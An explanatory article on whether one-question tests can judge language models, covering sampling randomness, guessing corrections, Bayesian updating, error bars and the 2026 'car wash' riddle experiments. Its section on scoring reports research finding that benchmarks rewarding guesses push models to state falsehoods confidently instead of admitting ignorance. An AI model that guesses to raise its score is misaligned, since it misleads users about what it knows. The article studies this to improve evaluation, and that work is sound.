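# Whether single-fact tests can assess language models on instruction following, consistency and logic

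## The single-fact test and the abilities it is used to judge

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large language models, and people often judge a chatbot by asking it a quick question to which they already know the answer. A single-fact test is one short question with one checkable answer, used to judge a model, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Some popular quick tests are closer to riddles, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, but people use them in the same way.

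Informal testing of language models is common, but it seldom consists of a single question. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about how they try out models. About 82% had tested a model informally and 74% had tried tasks from their own work, while 18% had a "golden prompt", a specific test they always use to judge a model quickly. Asked which aspects of a response matter most, 92% chose correctness and only 20% chose stability or consistency. The volunteers came from social media and nearly all had a technical background, so the results are weak evidence of how the general public tests chatbots.

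### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers train a language model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that for any prompt, the text a user types, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, until the reply is complete. On this account, a model "knows" the capital of Australia if "Canberra" gets a high probability after a suitable question.

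A model's pick of the next token usually involves chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random choice, which engineers call sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the most likely token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 80% and "Sydney" 20% at temperature 1. The probability of "Canberra" rises to about 94% at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 67% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, it approaches 100%. At temperature 1, one user in five would get the wrong city and might dismiss the model. A weaker model with the two probabilities reversed would satisfy one user in five by answering correctly.

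Chance can affect longer replies more, because each token the software picks becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) points out that, at any temperature above zero, this can lead to inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions.

Responses often still vary at temperature zero, a setting that should remove the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This happens because a server processes many users' requests together, and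 the number of requests, which changes from moment to moment, affects the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is enough to change the chosen token when two are almost equally likely.

Both birthplaces are correct. The same answer can be worded in different ways, so counting distinct texts can make a model look more erratic than it is. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested two small older models. For one of them, gpt-4o-mini, the number of distinct texts was about 24% of the number of runs at temperature zero, and at 0.7 almost every run produced a new text. These figures don't show how often the facts changed.

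How much the machinery matters also depends on the question. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), variation from the machinery has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Any large current model probably gives the name of a famous capital a probability near 1, but an obscure date may well fall in the middle range.

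Most people who test a chatbot never see the temperature setting, and developers are losing access to it too. Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions reject any temperature other than the default, and that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Anyone who asks a current model a question once therefore sees only one of the replies it could have given.

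### Turns, benchmarks and judge models

A turn is one message in a conversation, from either the user or the model. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, a reference page for programmers, the programmer's software resends the earlier turns with each new message, and the model generates the next message from the whole text. A multi-turn test requires the model to use or respect what came in earlier turns, so an opening question cannot be one.

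The same page lists an optional web search tool. With search on, the model may get the right capital from a web page it has just retrieved. In that case, a tester would be wrong to treat the answer as evidence of the model's stored knowledge.

Researchers mostly compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) contrasts benchmarks with the "anecdotal" method of asking a model some questions and forming an impression. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each much like a single-fact test. The questions must be worded carefully so that each has only one correct answer. For example, "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is not allowed because "Chicago"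 and the name of a law firm are both correct, so the question has to ask which city or which company.

Scoring is easy when the answer is one word. For open-ended replies, researchers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Wei and colleagues used one even for short answers, because a model may give the correct name within a longer sentence. They checked 300 of its gradings and disagreed with two. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81% relied at least partly on exact matches with a reference answer and 17% used judge models.

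### Five abilities

People who test a chatbot by asking it for a capital city usually want to learn about more than its knowledge of capitals. They have several different abilities in mind, and everyday words such as "smart" or "reliable" obscure the differences.

| Ability | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Giving a correct fact in reply to a question | Asked for the capital of Australia, the model answers "Canberra". |
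| Instruction following | Producing a response that meets the requirements the user has stated | Asked for a formal summary of at most fifty words, the model writes 46 formal words. |
| Repeat consistency | Giving the same answer when the same question comes again | In ten separate conversations, the model names the same capital ten times. |
| Logical consistency | Giving answers to related questions that can all be true together | After answering that Ann is older than Ben, the model does not answer that Ben is older than Ann. |
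| Coherence | Giving replies that fit the conversation so far and do not contradict it | After the user mentions being vegetarian, the model does not suggest roast chicken for dinner. |

Each checkable requirement on a response, such as the fifty-word limit or the formal tone, is a constraint.

None of these abilities guarantees the others. A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital in ten out of ten conversations has perfect repeat consistency but is wrong every time. If it also places the national parliament in Sydney, on the ground that parliaments sit in capitals, its answers are logically consistent as well. Logical consistency and coherence both rule out contradiction, but logical consistency also applies to answers given in separate conversations. Coherence concerns a single conversation, and a reply can fail it without contradicting anything, by ignoring what the user has said.

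One task often draws on several abilities at once. Bean and colleagues note that 21% of the benchmarks in their review require a specific output format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model may have the right fact but lose the mark because it formatted the answer incorrectly.

### An invented conversation

In an invented conversation, a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". The user then sets a rule that every later answer must be under ten words, and the chatbot agrees. The user next asks two linked questions. Asked whether Sydney has more people than Canberra, the chatbot answers "yes", and asked whether Australia's capital is its largest city, it answers "no". Finally, the user objects that the capital is surely Sydney, and the chatbot replies, "No, the capital is Canberra, not Sydney."

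The opening question tests factual recall and only the most basic instruction following, since the reply has to address the question. The user has set no constraints, there is no earlier turn to take into account, and there is no second answer that could contradict the first. A chatbot that loses track of every rule after two messages could have given the same opening reply.

The standing rule tests instruction following because it applies to every later reply. The chatbot is most likely to break it in the last reply, where a long, polite explanation that the capital really is Canberra would be correct but would break the rule. Each reply under the rule needs its own check, because keeping to nine words once does not show that the chatbot will do so three messages later.

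The linked questions test logical consistency. If Canberra is the capital and Sydney has more people, the capital cannot be the largest city, so answering "yes" to both questions would contradict the opening answer. A tester could spot the contradiction without knowing anything about Australia. This is a practical advantage over a single-fact test, which requires the tester to know the right answer. However, the contradiction alone does not show which answer is false.

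The user's objection then tests coherence. If the chatbot had apologised and switched to Sydney, it would have contradicted its opening reply and left the user with a false belief about a fact it had first got right. Rejecting every objection would not solve this, because users sometimes object with good reason, and a useful chatbot has to give way when they do.

This conversation does not test repeat consistency. To measure it, the user would have to ask the opening question again in new conversations. Asking again in the same conversation would be a poor substitute, because the chatbot would compute its new answer from text that includes its earlier one.

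### Reliability and validity

Any test, whether of a chatbot or a person, can be judged on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how far the test gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how far it measures the ability it is said to measure. A driving examiner who only asks learners what a red light means will get the same answers every week but won't find out whether they can park.

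*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) states that reliability is necessary but not sufficient, because a benchmark can reproduce the same score while leaving out much of the ability in question. Asking for the capital of Australia may well be a very reliable test, which is part of its appeal. If a large model answers "Canberra" on every attempt, the tester gets the same clear result each time and can mistake that consistency for evidence about abilities the question doesn't test.

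Kearns explains why validity is harder to establish. Nobody can measure an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly, as one measures height. A tester sees only answers to particular questions, and each answer reflects both the ability and some error, which may come from the circumstances or from the question itself, for example if a phrase is confusing. These errors tend to cancel out over many questions, but a tester with only one question cannot separate the ability from the error. Adding questions of the same sort helps only up to a point. A thousand questions about capitals would measure precisely how well a model knows capitals, but they would still include no standing rule and no objection from a user.

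A test has content validity if its tasks cover the ability it is meant to measure. One question about one fact lacks content validity as a test of a whole assistant. A narrow test can still have predictive validity, which means that its result predicts how the model will do on other tasks. If models that get certain facts right also turned out to follow instructions and keep their answers consistent, a quick factual question could be a useful signal despite covering almost nothing. This is the strongest argument for the single-fact test, and only data from many models can show whether it holds.

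### Three claims from one right answer

A tester who reads "Canberra" on the screen may draw any of three conclusions:

1. The model gave this answer once.
2. The model reliably knows this fact.
3. The model is a good assistant.

The first is an observation, and it is certain unless the tester misread the answer. The second is a claim about answers the tester has not seen, those the model would give on another run, to a reworded question, or after an objection. One right answer gives this claim some support, but a model that lacks the knowledge or ability in question can still answer correctly by chance. The probability of such a chance success depends partly on the guess rate, the probability of guessing the right answer, which is one in four for a question with four options. A model that nearly always answers correctly can also happen to give a wrong answer on the test and look ignorant.

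The third claim covers every ability in the table and others too. Even if we were certain of the second claim, the third would remain open, since a model can know a fact thoroughly and still ignore a word limit. Much is unknown even about factual accuracy. In 2024, Wei and colleagues, whose benchmark contains thousands of short factual questions, left open whether models that do well on them also write accurate long answers.

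Judging an assistant by a single-fact test involves two inferences that need testing. The first, from one answer to reliable knowledge of the fact, is mainly a question of reliability, which probability theory and repeated runs can help assess directly. The second, from reliable knowledge of the fact to the quality of the assistant, is a question of validity and requires tests of the other abilities and comparisons across many models.

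## What probability theory says about one right answer

A right answer to a single question can come from knowledge or luck. Probability theory lets a tester work out how likely each explanation is and how many more questions it would take to decide between them. Most of the methods are older than chatbots, because teachers who set multiple-choice exams have faced the same problem for a century.

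### Correcting a score for guessing

The simplest model of guessing assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly. It knows a share p of the answers and gets all of these right. It guesses on the remaining share, 1 − p, and each guess is right with probability g, the guess rate. The expected share of right answers, P, is then

P = p + (1 − p)g

A tester sees P and wants to know p. Subtracting g from both sides leaves P − g = p(1 − g), so

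p = (P − g)/(1 − g)

If a chatbot gets 40% of a set of four-option questions right, and the guess rate is 25%, then p is 0.15 divided by 0.75, or 20%. The chatbot gets a fifth of the questions right without guessing and another fifth by guessing, so half of its right answers are lucky guesses.

Some exams make the same correction by deducting points. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow, 2023) identifies 21 scoring methods from 258 sources. One method, from 1924, gives a point for each right answer and deducts 1/(n − 1) points for each wrong one, where n is the number of options. With 40 right and 60 wrong answers on 100 four-option questions, the chatbot would score 40 − 60/3 = 20.

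The correction assumes that all the wrong options attract a guesser equally. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to simulate exams and acknowledges that it leaves out partial knowledge. Real test-takers often have some. *A Family of Sequential Item Response Models for Multiple-Choice, Multiple-Attempt Test Items* points out that a test-taker who can rule out all but two options has a 50% chance of guessing right. A language model that did this on every four-option question, without being sure of any answer, would get half right, and the formula would credit it with knowing a third.

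The opposite error occurs when a model favours particular wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered "2" or "3" every time, though the right answer is 1. Ten guesses, each equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, would have had a 94% chance of including the right answer.

The same habit distorts a corrected score. For example, a model might know 20% of the answers on a four-option test. On the other questions, it might pick one tempting wrong option half the time and guess evenly among all four the rest of the time. It would get 30% right, but the correction formula would estimate that it knows only 7%.

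Questions without listed options have no fixed guess rate. A model that knew no capitals and always named the country's largest city would be right about France and wrong about Australia, so a question about Australia is the better test of whether a model knows capitals.

### How far one right answer should shift a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence. It is easiest to apply with odds. The tester starts with the odds that the model has the ability in question and multiplies them by the ratio of the probability that a model with the ability answers correctly to the probability that a model without it does.

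If a model with the ability always answers correctly and a model without it guesses, a right answer multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/g, where g is the chance of guessing correctly. If a tester starts with even odds (50%), a right answer to a two-option question raises the odds to 2 to 1 (67%), and a right answer to a four-option question raises them to 4 to 1 (80%). A question about an obscure person's birthday has about 365 possible answers, so a lucky guess is far less likely.

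| Belief before the answer | After a right answer, two options | Four options | 365 possible dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 31% | 98% |
| 50% | 67% | 80% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 95% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The starting belief matters most when the answer is easy to guess. Two testers who begin at 10% and 90% still disagree widely after the model answers a four-option question correctly, but nearly agree after it gives a correct birthday.

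Capable models also make occasional mistakes. If a model with the ability answers correctly 90% of the time, a right answer to the four-option question raises the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to 78%, instead of 80%, and a wrong answer lowers it from 50% to 12%. A wrong answer shifts the probability more than a right one here because a model without the ability is wrong three times in four.

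All these figures concern the ability to answer that kind of question, and the tester needs a different ratio for any other ability. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that models rarely make up country capitals, since these appear many times in the training data. Suppose that 99% of the models that respect word limits name Australia's capital correctly, and that 98% of the models that ignore them do too. The answer "Canberra" then raises a tester's belief that a model respects word limits from 50% to 50.3%. These two percentages of correct answers are invented, and real ones would require data from many models. But if nearly every model answers a question correctly, a right answer can hardly be strong evidence of anything that only some models have.

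### How many right answers are enough

So far, we have assumed that a model either has the ability or lacks it. In practice, a model that picks its words partly at random has a success rate on each question, anywhere from 0% to 100%. A tester with no idea of that rate can start with a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the formula for updating this prior. After s successes and f failures, the belief about the success rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f. For one success and no failures, the probability that the true rate lies below x is x². Cutting off 2.5% at each end leaves a 95% range from about 16% to 99%, so one right answer rules out little besides very poor performance.

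The more familiar formula for an error bar doesn't work for a single right answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged researchers to report error bars with benchmark scores. For right-or-wrong questions, the usual 95% error bar extends 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n) on either side of the score, where s is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. If every answer is right, 1 − s is zero and the error bar has zero width, so even one right answer would appear to prove the model perfect.

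Bowyer and colleagues tested this method on 80,000 simulated sets of 3 to 100 results. Even with 100 results, error bars that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They consider the method sound for benchmarks with thousands of questions but recommend other methods for those with fewer than a few hundred.

The range narrows slowly as the run of successes gets longer. For ten right answers out of ten, the "exact" method sets the lower limit at the success rate that would produce ten in a row only 2.5% of the time. Solving x¹⁰ = 0.025 gives about 69%. This method is somewhat cautious, and the uniform prior gives a lower limit of 72%. By either method, a model that fails more than one time in four could still have answered all ten correctly.

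A tester needs 59 straight successes to exclude a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence, because a model with that failure rate has a 5.1% chance of getting through 58 attempts without a failure and a 4.8% chance of getting through 59. Excluding a 1% failure rate takes 299 straight successes. These figures hold only if the success rate stays constant, so the tester has to start counting again if the developer changes the model.

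A tester with limited time can choose which questions to repeat. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a procedure that updates its estimates after every reply and next asks the question whose outcome is least certain. A few replies per question are enough for a usable estimate across a benchmark. A tester using this procedure would soon stop asking about famous capitals and instead repeat questions the model sometimes gets wrong.

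Short tests work well when a candidate's knowledge is far from the pass mark. Pink and colleagues calculated how many five-option questions an exam needs to classify a candidate correctly 95% of the time, if candidates should pass when they know at least half the answers. Three questions are enough for a candidate who knows 85% of the answers, but a candidate who knows 45% needs about 400 because that is close to the pass mark. With a single question, a candidate who knows only a quarter of the answers would pass 40% of the time. A short test can therefore be a reasonable way to spot a very weak or very strong model, if the tester only wants to know about the kind of question on the test.

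### Comparing two models with one question

If 1,000 people each ask a model one question that it answers correctly 95% of the time, about 50 will get a wrong answer. They may well post screenshots, while the other 950 have nothing remarkable to share.

Bad luck is especially misleading when someone compares two chatbots. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and a user asks both the same question. If their errors are independent, the possible results are:

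- The weaker model alone is right 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3).
- The stronger model alone is right 28% of the time (0.7 × 0.4).
- Both are right or both are wrong 54% of the time.

The most likely result is a tie. When one model wins, it is the weaker one in 18 cases out of 46, or 39%. A gap of ten percentage points is large enough to matter in daily use, but a single question is only slightly better than a coin toss at identifying the better model.

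*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes declaring one model better than another only when the ranges for their accuracy do not overlap. After one question each, the 95% range is 16% to 99% for a model that was right and 1% to 84% for a model that was wrong, so the two overlap from 16% to 84%. The rule is cautious, since two ranges can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is clear.

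Comparing the models question by question is more sensitive. By Miller's formula, this takes about 350 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the 70% and 60% models, with a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. In Miller's own example, which uses different assumptions, detecting a three-point gap takes about 1,000 questions.

Fewer questions are needed if the models tend to miss the same ones. In the extreme case, the stronger model correctly answers every question the weaker one does, plus another 10% of the questions. The two models then tie on nine questions in ten, but the weaker model never wins, so about 70 questions are enough.

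### Difficulty and the guessing floor

Some questions separate strong models from weak ones much better than others. Exam designers study this with item response theory, a branch of statistics that gives each question its own curve. The curve shows how the probability of a right answer rises with the ability of the test-taker. In the three-parameter version, the probability is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

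Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the question, a the steepness of the curve and c the guessing floor. The formula is the guessing model with an S-shaped curve in place of the fixed share p. A test-taker with hardly any ability still has a probability c of being right. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) discusses a curve of the same form for predicting scores on whole benchmarks, with a floor that allows for right answers by chance.

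The table below applies the formula to three invented four-option questions. The weaker model has an ability of 0, the stronger one an ability of 2, and the steepness is 1.

| Question | Weaker model is right | Stronger model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy (difficulty −4) | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Medium (difficulty 1) | 45% | 80% |
| Very hard (difficulty 6) | 25% | 26% |

The very easy question, similar to one about a famous capital, almost never separates the two models. The very hard question is no better, because both models score close to chance and nearly every right answer is luck. Only the medium question is informative, but the weaker model still answers it correctly 45% of the time.

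Removing the answer options makes a single question better at telling models apart. If the medium question were open-ended and impossible to guess, the weaker model would be right 27% of the time and the stronger model 73%. A right answer would then be 2.7 times as likely from the stronger model, compared with 1.8 times with the options. A tester who insists on a single question should therefore choose an open-ended one that some of the models being tested are likely to get wrong. It will need replacing as models improve, since a medium question for one generation may be very easy for the next.

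### When guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than answering "I don't know". A chatbot that can correctly answer 20% of the questions on a four-option test would score 20% if it answered "I don't know" to the rest, and 40% on average if it guessed at random.

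Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason language models state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, so scoring that rewards guessing tends to produce models that guess. Their 2025 review of ten prominent benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth only partial credit. On SimpleQA, one OpenAI model scored slightly higher than another that gave far fewer wrong answers.

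Their explanation also involves the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. This stage already makes the model tend to invent answers about facts that rarely appear in the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but benchmark scoring discourages this.

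A person who tries out a chatbot with one question usually counts "I don't know" as a failure, the same as a wrong answer. Suppose two chatbots face a four-option question that neither can answer. One guesses and the other admits that it doesn't know. Under this rule, the guesser looks better a quarter of the time and no worse the rest of the time. Yet many users would be better off with the one that admits it doesn't know, especially if a wrong answer could do harm.

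One remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 60% confidence, its expected score is −0.6, so it should answer "I don't know".

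The exam rule from 1924 is a special case. With four options, it deducts a third of a point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 25%. A blind guess then gains nothing on average, but a model that gives one option a probability even slightly above 25% still scores higher on average by answering.

Penalties for wrong answers make a difference only if they change when a model answers. In simulations by Pink and colleagues, every candidate answered every question, and the same candidates passed under three scoring rules with different penalties once the pass marks were adjusted. A model can respond to a penalty if the question states it. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models, which more often declined to answer as the penalty rose. They acknowledge that ordinary users seldom state how serious a mistake would be, so a test with stated penalties is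 less like everyday use.

### Several checks instead of one

Asking more questions is the simplest protection against a lucky guess. A model that guesses on yes/no questions has a 1 in 2 chance of getting one right, but a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of getting five independent ones right (½⁵). A tester who starts with even odds that the model has the ability would be 97% confident that it does after five right answers. With four options per question, a guesser's chance of getting all five right falls to 1 in 1,024.

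These figures hold only if the checks are independent. If the right answer to all five questions is "yes", a model that says "yes" to everything passes every time. A tester can prevent this by including questions whose answer is "no". The same care is necessary in tests of logical consistency, where two unrelated guesses can agree by chance.

Models also tend to get questions on the same material right or wrong together. DROP, one benchmark in Miller's analysis, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for this made the margin of error three times as large as the simple formula suggested, which is about as wide as one would expect from 1,000 unrelated questions.

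The problem may be common. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed results from more than 4,000 models on a popular set of benchmarks. They found that answers to some questions were still correlated after they allowed for the abilities the benchmarks were meant to measure.

Asking the same question repeatedly shows how often the model gets it right, but cannot correct for the question being unusually easy or hard. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking every question twice reduces the variance of the overall score, a measure of its random error, by a third. More repeats can reduce it by at most two thirds in total, and only new questions can remove the rest.

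A tester who tries many models should also expect some to do well by luck. Among 32 models that all guess, on average one will get all of five yes/no questions right. If the tester reports only that model's result, it will look like good evidence of ability. Asking the model five new questions would usually show that it was guessing.

### What one failure or one success can prove

A single wrong answer refutes a claim that a model is always right, such as a company's claim that its chatbot never gets a capital wrong. No run of right answers can prove such a claim, since even 299 in a row leave room for a failure rate just under 1%.

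However, few users need a model that is never wrong, and one failure is weak evidence against the claim that a model is usually right. A model that is right 95% of the time will fail one time in twenty, so a single failure is consistent with that rate.

A model's failure may also be weak evidence about other models, even those from the same developer. DeepSeek-V3 could not count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but Kalai and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, spelled out the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

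One success can be strong evidence if it was very unlikely to happen by luck. Suppose a tester picks ten letters at random and asks for a ten-line poem whose lines start with those letters in order. If the first letters of lines were spread evenly over the alphabet, the chance of matching all ten by accident would be about 1 in 141 trillion. Even a tester who was almost certain that the model could not follow such an instruction should change their mind after one correct poem. This test takes no longer than asking for a country's capital, and it shows that the model can meet at least one kind of constraint.

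The tester still has to rule out explanations other than luck. A model may have seen the solution to a well-known puzzle in its training data or found it through a web search. Both are unlikely for the poem if the tester chooses new letters at random. A correct birthday for an obscure person is also hard to guess, but it shows only that the model could supply that date.

A success of this kind proves that a model can do something, but not that it usually does. For one benchmark, *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* finds a 90% probability that the success rate on even the hardest task is at least 3%. At a rate of 3%, software that can check each result and try again has a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while a user who asks only once has a 97% chance of seeing a failure.

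## Experiments that ask one question many times

A tester can measure how often a model gets a question right by asking it many times, each time in a new conversation. The best-known experiment of this kind dates from early 2026. Its raw data are public, so we can see how much a single result depended on chance.

### The car wash experiment

In February 2026, a riddle spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces it to a Mastodon user who tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four answered "walk", but the right answer is "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash.

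The riddle tests a common-sense inference, not a stored fact, since the model has to notice a requirement that the user has not mentioned.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Wunderlich asked each model once, then ten more times, and no model had access to its earlier attempts. In the single run, 11 answered "drive" and 42 answered "walk".

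| Right answers in ten runs | Models | Of these, right in the single run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 to 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 0 | 33 | 1 |

Over ten runs, five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right some of the time. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, was the only one of those 33 that had been right in the earlier single run. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong in the single run but right in six of the ten later runs. The single run therefore ranked Sonar above GLM-4.7, although GLM-4.7 did better over ten runs.

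### A steady total and a shaky list of winners

The models gave 106 right answers in the 530 repeated runs. At that rate, asking all 53 models once should produce about 10.6 right answers, close to the 11 that Wunderlich saw. The five models that were right in every run account for 5 of the expected 10.6, and the 15 that were right in only some runs account for the other 5.6, which is more than half.

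If we take the ten-run rates as exact, a new single run of all 53 models would usually produce between 8 and 13 passes. Which models passed would vary much more than how many did, and two such runwould produce the same list of passing models only about once in 700 tries. The single run was therefore a good measure of how models in general handled this question, but it didn't reliably show which ones could be trusted with it.

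The single run was still informative. In the repeated runs, the 11 models that had passed it answered correctly 75% of the time, compared with 6% for the 42 that had failed. But it did not distinguish Grok-4, which got ten out of ten, from Sonar, which got none.

A model guessing at random between the two options would be right half the time and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong ten times in a row. Yet 33 models were wrong all ten times. The short distance biases models so strongly toward "walk" that they are right by chance much less often than the number of options suggests.

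### What the reasons reveal

Some of the right answers came with irrelevant reasons. In Opper's single-run data, Sonar wrote mainly about pollution, favouring walking, but then chose "drive", partly to avoid leaving the car unattended. In Opper's *10x run results*, the larger Sonar Pro was right four times out of ten. It usually defended "drive" by arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a short drive. Both models search the web before answering, so some of their inconsistency may come from the search results.

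Even a sensible reason does not prove that a model made the inference. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) suggests also asking, as a control, whether the user should walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that understood the original question should now answer "walk", but one that answers "drive" whenever a car wash comes up will do so again.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, applied this idea to 100 scenarios and 14 models, running each question eight or ten times. Seven of the models did clearly worse on the controls, by 13 to 29 percentage points. Llama-4, for example, was right on 79% of the original questions and 51% of the controls. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro were also among the seven, so their scores of ten out of ten in Wunderlich's experiment may partly reflect a leaning towards the cautious answer.

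Many models can also reason in writing before they answer, which developers often call thinking. When Li and colleagues turned this on for four models, accuracy on the original questions changed by at most five points, but accuracy on the controls fell to 22% or lower. The models now applied the hidden requirement almost everywhere, including where it was absent. A tester who used only the original questions would have missed this.

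*The Model Says Walk* reports that, in every open-weight model it examined (one whose parameters anyone can download), a longer distance shifted the answer towards driving in much the same way whether or not the car had to be there. The need for the car added a roughly constant further shift towards driving. Such a model would probably pass the test if the car wash were five kilometres away, but passing would be little evidence that it had noticed the need for the car.

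A wrong answer does not show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions in which a distracting detail hides an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. These scores are not everyday failure rates, because Wu and colleagues kept the questions that a strong model got wrong. Some models spotted a trap but went along with the plan anyway. When asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task, these models could often supply it. *BrainBench* (2026), where models averaged 40% on riddles with an unstated physical requirement, also attributes the failures to knowledge that the models have but do not use.

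### The human comparison and the objection about intent

To compare people with the models, Wunderlich had the survey company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% answered "drive". Wunderlich claims that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but 48 is the number of models without a perfect score. Two of those models scored eight out of ten, so people beat 46.

Even 46 is more precise than the data allow. GPT-5 answered correctly in seven runs out of ten, which is far too close to the human figure of 71.5% to count as a defeat, and a model with ten out of ten could have a true success rate of only about 72%. The two percentages also measure different things. GPT-5's 70% is how often one model was right when its answer varied between runs, while the human figure is the share of people who were right, and most of them might well give the same answer every time.

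Some critics blame the question because it doesn't specify where the car is, and the user might only want to check prices or pay in advance. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* quotes IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky, who argues that such puzzles test whether a model can guess what a user intends. A wrong guess is no surprise if the tester deliberately makes the question unclear. A few of the wrong answers fit this view. Claude Opus 4.1 recommended walking there first to look around or pay, and said that the user would have to bring the car later.

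Thinkingaides, in *The Car Wash Test*, replies that the conventions of ordinary conversation settle the matter. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker has mentioned whatever is relevant. So if the user mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume that the car is with the user and runs, and that the user wants to wash it at the car wash.

This is a good defence of "drive" as the right answer, and most of the wrong answers are about fuel, parking and exercise, with no mention of another reading. But part of the objection still holds, because a model now needs to interpret the speaker as well as draw the inference. Both skills are useful in an assistant, and one wrong answer doesn't show which of them failed.

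### The same riddle in other settings

Wunderlich used one wording and each provider's default settings. Opper has a commercial interest in the result, since the article recommends the company's own features for giving models more context. Anyone can check the counts against the published answers, but other experiments show how much the counts depend on the set-up.

*The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) reports 89 single runs, nearly all with a reworded question about a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away. Horrocks tested the chat products that ordinary subscribers use, often with thinking switched on. The models answered correctly in 55 runs (62%), compared with 20% of Wunderlich's repeated runs. With thinking off, four versions of ChatGPT from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 gave the same wrong answer, word for word, so they hardly count as four separate failures. With thinking on, all of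 them except GPT-5.4 passed.

Horrocks's methodology page, *The Carwash Test*, defends asking only once on the grounds that many deployed assistants get no second chance. This is a good reason to count only first responses, but a tester needs many of them to estimate how often a model is right. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, which Horrocks attributes to an update. With one run on each date, a model that is right half the time would show the same pattern a quarter of the time without any update.

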